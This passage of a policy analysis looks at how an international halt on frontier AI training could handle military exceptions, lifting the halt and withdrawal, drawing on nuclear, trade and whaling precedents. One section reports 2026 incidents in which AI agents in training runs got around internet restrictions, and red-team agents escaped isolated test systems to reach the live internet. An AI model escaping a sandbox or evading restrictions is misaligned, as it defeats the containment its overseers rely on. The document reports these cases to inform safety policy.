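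### Carve-outs in other treaties and laws

The NPT has a gap for naval reactors. States without nuclear weapons may not make nuclear explosives, but they may use nuclear material to power submarines. The standard inspection agreement lets them withdraw material from inspection for this use. The state must notify the IAEA, promise not to use the material in explosives, and keep the agency informed of the material's total quantity and composition. Inspections resume when the material returns to peaceful use. The state and the agency must agree on timing and reporting, but the state doesn't need the agency's approval for the military activity or have to reveal its secrets. No state had used this procedure before Australia and Brazil, which both plan nuclear-powered submarines, began discussing arrangements with the IAEA.

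The European Union's AI Act has a broader exclusion. It does not apply to AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the user is a public body or a private company. If someone later uses a military system for civilian purposes, the Act applies to that use.

The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI and human rights excludes national defence from its scope. A state also doesn't have to apply the convention to activities that protect its national security interests, on the understanding that it respects international law and its own democratic institutions. The state can decide that an activity qualifies for this exemption without anyone else's approval.

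The nuclear procedure is the most useful precedent for a halt, because it keeps a record of quantities while protecting military secrets. The comparison is limited because an exempt cluster that trains a large model produces what a halt is meant to prevent, while a submarine reactor working as intended doesn't produce a bomb. The AI Act's method would apply too late, because a military model's training is over by the time the model moves to civilian use.

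### What the MIRI draft allows

The MIRI draft has no military exception. Each party promises not to do training runs above the limits, so the ban covers its armed forces. Military clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents must be in declared facilities, like any others. Armies can still run existing models, and the draft's research restrictions don't cover work on specific applications that doesn't advance general capabilities. A navy could keep using a current model to summarize intelligence reports, and perhaps develop a better system for steering drones.

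Article VII makes one concession to secrecy by letting the technical body adapt its checks to a site's sensitivity, for example by using more automated monitoring and giving foreign inspectors less physical access. Scher and colleagues explain that militaries and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring of their data centres, some of which have nothing to do with AI, but insist that the parties must still verify that these sites aren't doing dangerous work. They also admit that unequal treatment could look unfair.

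But this concession applies to checks on chip use, and Article IV sets separate rules for training. Suppose the US Air Force wants to fine-tune a model on classified satellite images, using 5 × 10²² FLOP. That is too little compute to fall under the ban on post-training, but enough to require approval. The Air Force would have to give the technical body supervised access to all the code and data, and an on-site Chinese inspector would have to approve the run in writing. The People's Liberation Army would need an American inspector's approval for a similar run. Neither government is likely to accept this, and their defence ministries would probably try to change this clause first.

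They could try to use the exemptions in Article IV. The technical body may authorize exemptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and anything else its Director-General considers safe. An exemption can permit training above 10²⁴ FLOP under the body's oversight, or presume approval for smaller runs. The United States and China can each veto an exemption. Training AI for military use isn't on the list, but the general wording doesn't exclude it, and the article sets no maximum size or expiry date for an exempt run.

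The two vetoes protect against an exemption that benefits only one side, but less well against a trade in which Washington accepts a Chinese military exemption and Beijing accepts an American one. Both governments would then be complying with the text while training the systems it is meant to prevent. Negotiators could prevent this by barring exemptions for general-purpose models, whoever trains them, and by setting a maximum size for exempt training runs.

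The draft also has a different kind of security clause, Article XII, which lets a party sabotage or attack another's AI facilities as a last resort if this is "necessary and proportionate" to stop the development of superintelligence. Like the clause in the Nicaragua case, it omits the words "it considers". The Executive Council reviews the action afterwards, but the United States or China could block a finding against itself.

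### Two days on an exempt cluster

A tariff that a government wrongly justifies on security grounds raises prices until somebody removes it. A single exempt training run could do permanent damage, and it would not take long. At half utilization, 10,000 H100s perform about 4.95 × 10¹⁸ operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, so they reach the draft's main limit in

10²⁴ ÷ (4.95 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 202,000 seconds, or about 2.3 days.

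This is about twice the time in the MIRI draft's timetable, which assumes 8-bit arithmetic. The table shows what exempt clusters of different sizes could do, again assuming 16-bit arithmetic.

| Exempt H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Total in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 1 year | 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 1,000 | 23 days | 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 10,000 | 2.3 days | 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 100,000 | 5.6 hours | 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP |

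In a year, the cluster of 10,000 chips could complete more than 150 runs at the limit, or a single run of 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would be comparable to some of the largest runs before the halt. A data centre of this size is modest for a frontier developer, so an exception that sounds narrow in a treaty could preserve a complete frontier programme.

The exception would also weaken the halt elsewhere. A company ordered to stop could offer to continue its work for the army. Inspectors who found an unusual computing cluster could no longer treat secrecy about it as a warning sign. A rival that couldn't see inside the exempt sites would have to assume the worst, and might start a programme of its own.

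### Would the major powers sign without one?

Those who favour an exception argue that the alternative is no treaty. Public statements in 2026 give this argument some support. In September, after his summit with Xi, Donald Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He claimed that the United States was at least a year ahead of China and said he did not want to open American AI to China. He was speaking about AI in general, not about military exemptions, and neither government appears to have published a position on a security exception to a halt. The two governments agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, so they are willing to negotiate on some military matters.

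In the Russian case at the WTO, the United States argued that there are no legal criteria for judging a state's view of its security interests. China accepted that the panel could review Russia's claim but urged extreme caution, and it referred to a country's "sole discretion" over its own security interests. China might be less willing to accept review of its own military programmes.

Finke expects states to be more likely to violate an agreement that takes away too much of their sovereignty. In his scenario, no party can switch off another's chips, and reputation is the main reason to comply. A controlled exception might be better than secret cheating, because the parties would know how much training was going on.

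Arms control offers evidence on the other side. *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) notes that almost all trade agreements have an escape clause, but that the ABM Treaty, the INF Treaty and most of the SALT agreements do not. Those treaties had withdrawal clauses or time limits. The conventions on chemical and biological weapons have no exception for a state that thinks it needs the weapons, although both cover matters of national security.

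Rosendorff and Milner suggest that leaders face fewer sudden domestic pressures in arms control than in trade, partly because the military often helps negotiate the treaty. A halt would have a purpose similar to arms control, but as in trade, many companies would want relief, so the arms control precedent is only moderately reassuring. Still, it suggests that governments can do without a right to continue the banned activity. They will probably insist more firmly on keeping secrets, which a treaty can protect without permitting large training runs.

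### Secret clusters that cannot train

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets countries protect military secrets through managed access without allowing them to make chemical weapons. During a challenge inspection, the host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit inspectors to a random selection of rooms. The host must still make every reasonable effort to show that what inspectors can't see has nothing to do with the suspected violation.

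In a military data centre, inspectors could count the chips, check the cables and measure the power supply without reading any data. Article VII of the MIRI draft already lets the technical body restrict the speed of connections between chips. An army could therefore have a classified cluster with connections too slow for large training runs, at least with current methods. Inspectors would need to check the hardware regularly, because engineers could swap in faster cables.

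Domestic law can undo such an arrangement. The 1998 American law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security. The convention has no such exception, so the United States in effect wrote itself a self-judging clause. A halt should require each government to show, before its ratification counts, that its law contains nothing similar.

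*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) proposes compute limits for military AI, with tamper-resistant monitoring in the participating countries. The paper's hypothesis is that compute is more closely tied to particular risks in military systems than in AI generally. This may be true of a model built to guide missiles, but it offers little help with a general-purpose model that an army owns. A ceiling on exempt compute should therefore apply to the total that a state uses, whatever it calls the project. If the ceiling were 64 H100-equivalents in one declared cluster, the state would need a year to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, but would still have room for small classified projects.

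### The price of using an exception

Rosendorff and Milner argue that an escape clause works only if using it carries a penalty. In their model, two governments cooperate on trade over many periods, but each faces unpredictable domestic pressure to break the rules. In any period, B is what a government would gain by breaking the rules, and k is the agreed penalty for using the escape clause. K is the largest penalty the government would accept to stay in the agreement instead of breaking it for good.

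If B is less than k, the government keeps to the rules. If B is more than k and k is no more than K, it pays the price, departs from the rules for one period and then returns. If B and k are both more than K, it abandons the agreement. The table uses invented numbers to show what a government does at three prices when K is 50.

| Gain from breaking the rules | Price of 2 | Price of 25 | Price of 80 |
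|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Uses the exception | Complies | Complies |
| 40 | Uses the exception | Uses the exception | Complies |
| 90 | Uses the exception | Uses the exception | Abandons the agreement |

At a price of 2, the government uses the exception every time and the agreement means little. At 80, it cannot afford to use the exception temporarily even when the pressure is greatest, so it leaves the agreement. A price of 25 discourages minor uses but keeps the government in. A government that wants the others to keep cooperating has a reason to pay, so no outside authority has to collect the payment. The treaty's institutions only need to confirm that it has paid.

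Trade law provides some evidence that states favor the exceptions that demand the least of them. A country that used GATT's main escape clause, Article XIX, had to compensate the exporters it harmed or face retaliation. Governments invoked that clause only 150 times between 1950 and 1994, but they used the less demanding rules against dumping (selling abroad at unfairly low prices) more than 2,000 times after 1970. The same thing could happen in a halt. If a security exception imposed heavy burdens and a medical exemption imposed none, states would present some military projects as medical, so every route to a large training run should impose similar burdens.

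A fee would be a poor way to limit use of the exception, because a government that expected a decisive military advantage would pay almost any sum. The agreement could instead require a state to give up computing capacity, for example by switching off five commercial chips for every exempt chip over the same period. Inspectors could confirm this at declared sites, and the state's own companies would complain if it used the exception too often.

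The model assumes that a government can break the rules for one period and then return to cooperation with no lasting harm. That may not hold for a halt, because if an exempt run created a dangerous system, no later payment would reverse it. The model also treats the two governments as identical, whereas a leader in AI and its rival would want different prices. A price can discourage small exempt projects, but ruling out a very large one requires a ceiling on project size.

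### What has to be ready before activation

| Repair | What it adds | Its weakness alone | What to settle before activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | The others know about an exempt project | It doesn't stop the project | Deadline and contents |
| Ceiling on exempt compute | Limits the largest possible run | Hidden chips may evade it | Number, list of sites and a baseline count |
| Managed access | Checks the ceiling while protecting secrets | The host may refuse | Full procedure, with practice visits |
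| Time limit | Prevents a permanent exemption | A large cluster needs only days | Maximum length and a ban on automatic renewal |
| Matching right | Removes the advantage of using the exception first | It may produce two dangerous projects | What the others may match |
| Cost for each use | Discourages minor uses | A desperate state will pay | Form of payment and a starting rate |

Negotiators could strengthen a notice rule in the WTO's agreement on services, which requires members to inform a council "to the fullest extent possible" about most of their security measures and when these end. Notice after the event would often be useless for a halt, so a state should give notice at least 14 days before an exempt run. The notice should include the maximum compute, the site and the end date, but not the military purpose.

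An exemption with a time limit still needs a ceiling. Without one, a 30-day exemption would give the cluster of 10,000 chips enough time for almost 13 runs at the main limit. A time limit is more useful when there is also a ceiling, because it forces a government to justify the project again before continuing.

With a matching right, if one state used 10²³ FLOP under the exception, its rival could use the same amount. This seems fair and would probably attract governments that fear being left behind, but a second secret project would add to the danger the halt is meant to reduce for everyone. It would be safer to let the rival respond to an exempt project with an additional inspection, and to allow matching in compute only below the ceiling.

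The technical body could later adjust what a government must give in return for an exemption, or clarify which small projects qualify. The ceiling and the inspection procedure need to be agreed before the halt begins, because after that a government with an exempt cluster has what it wants and little reason to accept new limits. Before the halt, neither government can be sure which of them will need the exception more, so both have more reason to accept limits.

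The list of exempt sites has to exist when the treaty enters into force. If inspectors found an unregistered military cluster after the halt was activated, the host would say it had always meant to declare the cluster, and nobody could prove otherwise. Each government should register its exempt sites in confidence and let the other side count the chips at each one. The treaty should treat any later claim that an undeclared cluster was military as an admission that the host broke the rules.

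## Can the treaty fix how a halt ends and who may leave it?

A government that has to shut down its secret clusters will want to know how long the shutdown will last. The terms for activating the halt determine only when it begins. The treaty also has to specify what ends the halt, and how one state can leave while it continues for the others.

The treaty should stay in force after the halt ends. It could return to standby, so that monitoring continues and the trigger can start another halt. If the treaty ended with the halt, states would lose the chip register and the inspectors just as training resumed.

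### Expiry or lifting

A halt can expire on a set date unless the parties renew it, or it can last until they lift it. Suppose that two years into a halt, the United States wants to resume training and China doesn't. In invented units, the United States would gain 30 from resuming and China would lose 50. If the halt expires unless both governments renew it, the United States can wait, so China has to offer concessions worth at least 30 and would offer up to 50. If the halt lasts until both lift it, China doesn't have to offer anything, and the United States can't win its consent, because China would want concessions worth at least 50 and the United States would gain only 30.

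In theory the halt continues under both rules, because China values it more than the United States values resuming. But under the first rule, China pays for the halt at every renewal, and it ends if the two sides fail to agree on a price.

The UN Security Council's sanctions on North Korea have no end date, so any permanent member can block their removal. But the panel of experts that reported on violations needed a new mandate every year. In March 2024, thirteen of the fifteen members voted to renew it and China abstained, but Russia vetoed the renewal and the panel closed a month later. The sanctions remained, with less monitoring. An AI halt with the same arrangement could lose its inspectors while the ban remained in force, so inspections should last at least as long as the ban.

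Open-ended measures can also outlast their purpose. The Council's 1990 sanctions on Iraq had no end date. By the late 1990s France and Russia wanted to relax them, but the United States and Britain could veto any change, and most of the economic sanctions lasted until after the 2003 invasion. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but gained little from doing so. A government that expects its rival never to agree to lift a halt has good reason not to sign.

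The NPT started with a fixed term of 25 years, partly because Italy and West Germany objected to an unlimited one. A majority of the parties would then decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for a further period, so no single state could end it by refusing. In 1995 the parties extended it indefinitely without a vote. States without nuclear weapons used the occasion to obtain promises on disarmament and a resolution on the Middle East. They have had no comparable deadline since, and many of them complain that the nuclear powers broke those promises. Majority voting would help less in an AI halt, because the halt would fail if either the United States or China refused to continue.

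The MIRI draft has unlimited duration. Scher and colleagues think that a pause of, say, five years might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short, and that leaders can always shorten a long halt later. Their draft only partly allows this, because amendments need the consensus of the Executive Council. Either original member could therefore keep the halt in force, as could any state that joined the Council later. The draft also requires a review conference every three years, which all parties may attend but which has no power to change anything.

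A halt can also end in practice without anyone formally lifting it. In the treaty version from If Anyone Builds It, one party's objection defeats an amendment, but the 15-member council can approve a new compute threshold by a majority of those voting. If only the minimum of ten members attend, six votes could raise the threshold a thousandfold, and the ban would remain in force but prohibit almost nothing. A treaty should therefore state how large an increase counts as lifting the halt, and require the amendment procedure for any increase that large.

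### Who could certify that it is safe?

The MIRI draft has no article on when the restrictions lift. In the main paper, Scher and colleagues suggest possible conditions: a field of alignment research that has been solving problems for years, a consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a cautious development project under global monitoring. They add that leaders might want solutions to unemployment or the concentration of power. Each extra condition gives a reluctant government another reason to refuse.

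An end date is the easiest condition to verify, but it is unrelated to the danger. A safety test would be more relevant, but testing a superintelligence after it is built would be too late, and a method that controls a weaker model may fail on a stronger one. Tests are more useful for relaxing the halt in steps. For example, after good results at 10²⁴ FLOP, the parties could allow a single joint project to train at 10²⁵ and study the model for a year before deciding on the next step. This wouldn't remove the risk, because a dangerous ability might first appear at the new level.

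In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a public statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. Its signatories, who include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, want the prohibition to stay in place until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The statement doesn't specify who would decide whether either condition had been met, which is reasonable in a public appeal, but a treaty would have to specify this.

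One candidate for the scientific part is the 40-member scientific panel on AI that the UN General Assembly created in August 2025. Its task is to assess evidence without prescribing policy, so a treaty would have to give it, or a body like it, a specific question. The parties could ask whether a described project has less than a 1 percent chance of escaping human control, and require 36 of the 40 members to say yes. Any five members could then block a finding. A simple majority would not show consensus, because a finding could pass with 19 members opposed.

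The choice of panel members could matter as much as the voting rule. Many of the people who best understand frontier models work for the companies that want to train them. In a precedent from biology, leading scientists called in 1974 for a pause in some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The next year, at a conference at Asilomar in California, researchers in the field agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules. Their decision has held up well, but most of them wanted to return to their laboratories. A treaty could exclude anyone with a financial interest in the panel's decision, but the panel would lose some expertise.

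Public support is even harder to certify. Pollsters can get different answers by changing the question, and China holds no competitive national elections. The parties could require a vote in each national legislature after the panel publishes its finding. This would measure public support only roughly, and hardly at all in China, but everyone could tell whether the vote had taken place.

Governments may also ignore the scientists. The International Whaling Commission agreed in 1982 to stop commercial whaling from the 1985–86 season. It promised to review the decision by 1990 in light of scientific advice and to consider setting new catch limits, which would need a three-quarters majority. Its scientists produced a method for setting safe limits, and the chair of the scientific committee resigned in 1993 because the Commission had not adopted it. The Commission accepted the method the next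 year but wanted an inspection scheme before using it, and its members never agreed on one. Many of them opposed whaling on ethical grounds, whatever the scientists found. Japan gave notice in December 2018, left the Commission on 30 June 2019 and resumed commercial whaling the next day.

The finding changed nothing because the moratorium remained the default. An AI halt could instead let a safety finding change the default. Until the panel reports that a project is safe, the halt would continue unless both governments lifted it. After a positive report, the restriction on that project would lapse in a year unless both voted to keep it. The more cautious government would have the leverage before the report, and the one that wanted to resume would have it afterward. Both would then pressure the panel, and a government that distrusts the panel's members would probably refuse the arrangement.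 But negotiators could agree on it while neither government knows which of them will want to resume first.

### How AI companies restarted in 2026

The pauses at AI companies in 2026 are the closest available evidence on how to restart frontier training. On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It had also stopped some other work after the Hugging Face incident, and was restarting it one workload at a time as each met new security requirements, with priority for safety research. A significant number of workloads were still on hold, as was the largest planned training run, while OpenAI tested the safeguards on smaller runs. It restarted the large run on 28 August.

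Anthropic also restarted in stages. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments (the simulated tasks on which models train) for several weeks. By 31 August most of this training had resumed, but some environments still needed a manual review and others needed a better automatic monitor. In April the company also froze changes to these environments for about a month, and no repaired environment could return to training until reviewers had certified it again. Even so, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which kept flawed environments in use.

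OpenAI paused training again in September after an agent in a training run got around the company's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot (IANS, *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*, 2026). The company said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, 2026). It also expected to have to pause again.

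This pause ended on 1 October, but OpenAI didn't announce the restart until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents escaped from isolated test systems and reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI fixed the flaws and decided it could resume training.

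The pause lasted 11 days by OpenAI's count, and nobody publicly announced its end for the next three weeks. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, described other weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. The Straits Times reported that OpenAI had told them it had repaired all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but that they had not verified the repairs. In a halt, a rival government would need to know about a restart beforehand. The treaty could require 30 days' notice of the first run above the old limit and have inspectors confirm that the agreed safeguards are in place.

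These cases support lifting a halt in stages, with safety research first and the largest runs last. They are much less useful for working out how two governments would agree to do it, because each company could end its own pause without anyone else's consent. The companies also had a problem they could work on directly, since engineers can find and close a gap in a security system within days. With superintelligence, nobody knows what repair would make it safe or how long that would take.

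A company that pauses alone loses ground to its rivals every week, which gives it a reason to restart early. Under an international halt, its rivals would have stopped too, but a government that suspected others of cheating would feel the same pressure. Even companies in one country can disagree about whether a pause is needed. In mid-August, while OpenAI was holding back its largest run, Anthropic said that its most capable models wouldn't need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its own report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for tools to coordinate such decisions "across labs and across countries", as quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

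### Notice and "supreme interests"

A state that can't get the halt lifted may decide to leave. Under Article X of the NPT, a party may withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject "have jeopardized the supreme interests of its country". It must give three months' notice to the other parties and the Security Council, with a statement of the events. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has nearly the same wording but requires six months' notice. In both treaties, the state itself judges whether its interests are in jeopardy, as with the self-judging security exceptions in trade law.

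North Korea has used the NPT's withdrawal clause twice. On 12 March 1993 it gave notice, citing American military exercises with South Korea and the IAEA's demand to inspect two suspicious sites. American and North Korean officials met in New York that June, and on 11 June, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect, North Korea suspended it. The notice period had given diplomats enough time to reach at least a temporary solution.

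On 10 January 2003 North Korea announced that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, effective the next day. It argued that it had already served all but one day of its notice in 1993, before suspending it. Many governments thought that it needed to give a new three months' notice, but the parties have never formally agreed on whether or when it left. The dispute soon mattered little in practice, because North Korea had already expelled the inspectors. The Security Council imposed broad sanctions only after North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006. A halt treaty can at least prevent a similar legal dispute by stating that a suspended notice lapses and that a state must give full notice again.

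The MIRI draft copies the "supreme interests" wording and sets the notice period at 12 months. A withdrawing state has to notify only the technical body and doesn't have to give its reasons. Negotiators should restore the requirement to state the events behind a withdrawal, because other governments may be able to address a specific complaint.

The dispute procedure in Article XI of the MIRI draft could deal with some complaints before a state withdraws. A party accused of a violation must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. The Executive Council can then examine the complaint and, if it finds a violation, order more monitoring, make the party give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend an attack on the facilities. Scher and colleagues hope this is fast enough that states will wait for a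 ruling before using force. But the article sets no deadline for the ruling, and the United States and China can each block a ruling against itself. A government with a justified complaint might therefore conclude that withdrawal is the only remedy it controls.

A standby treaty also has to deal with a state that gives notice because it expects activation. With a notice period of 12 months, a state that gave notice 11 months before activation would have to stop training for only one month. The treaty could allow withdrawal at short notice during the standby period, which would make joining less risky, but provide that activation restarts any notice period still running. The state would then have to observe the halt for a full 12 months.

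### Leaving with the chips

A notice period is useful only if the other states can act before the departing state becomes dangerous. After leaving the NPT, North Korea took almost four years to test a weapon. A state leaving a halt might need much less time, because its data centres would already exist. On the assumptions used earlier for exempt clusters, 100,000 H100s would reach the MIRI draft's limit in 5.6 hours. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP, a hundred times that limit, would take them about 23 days.

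| Text | Notice period | 10²⁶ FLOP runs that fit into it |
|---|---|---|
| NPT | 3 months | Almost 4 |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | 6 months | Almost 8 |
| MIRI draft | 12 months | More than 15 |

The state would still be bound during the notice period, so these runs would be violations. But a government that has announced its departure has less reason to worry about its reputation as a party to the treaty, and it would need to keep inspectors out for only three or four weeks. Giving notice should therefore trigger more inspections immediately.

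The nuclear test moratorium that began in late 1958 shows how much preparation matters when a halt ends. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing without a treaty or inspections. On 30 August 1961 the Soviet government announced that it would resume, and it exploded a bomb two days later. By early November it had carried out more than 50 tests. The United States tested underground within two weeks of the first Soviet test, but was not ready for a major series in the Pacific until April 1962. President Kennedy concluded that his country should never again offer "an uninspected moratorium". A year's notice would have given the United States time to catch up, but both sides would have spent that year preparing to test.

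The MIRI draft is designed to lengthen the restart time by taking away the hardware. During the notice period, a departing state must remove from its territory, or permanently disable, all its covered clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. The state also remains subject to sabotage or attack if there is credible evidence that it is pursuing superintelligence. Scher and colleagues say this goes beyond any withdrawal clause they could readily find. A state that complied might need many years to rebuild.

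A small country under pressure from both the United States and China might comply. The United States and China themselves would be very unlikely to dismantle their own data centres just after deciding that their supreme interests required them to leave, and an attack on either could start a war between nuclear powers. The clause comes close to forbidding those two governments from withdrawing, so they may refuse to sign it.

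Scher and colleagues mention ways to deprive a departing state of hardware with less need for its cooperation. Each of the two governments could install a switch in the other's clusters that would shut them down permanently, or the parties could put important data centres in third countries that could seize them. Both would make leaving less attractive but, like the digital permits discussed earlier, would give another country power over ordinary commercial computing.

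More modest duties could survive withdrawal. Under Article 70 of the Vienna Convention, withdrawal frees a state from future obligations unless the treaty provides otherwise. The NPT does not, and the standard inspection agreements last only as long as the state remains a party, so the right to inspect ends when a state leaves, which is when it matters most. A halt treaty could keep the chip register, the cameras and the inspectors' right to count chips in force for five years after a state leaves, even though the training ban would no longer bind it. The simplest way to do this may be to put these duties in a separate agreement with a longer notice period.

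Chip exporters could reserve the right to recover their chips, or at least to stop supplying parts and software updates, if a buyer left the halt or expelled inspectors. In 2009 the Security Council encouraged states that export nuclear material and equipment to require a similar right to its return if the buyer ends its inspection agreement. A condition like this on chip sales would have little force against the United States, where Nvidia designs most of the chips, and would lose force against China as its own industry grows. It would be more useful against the many states that will have to import their chips.
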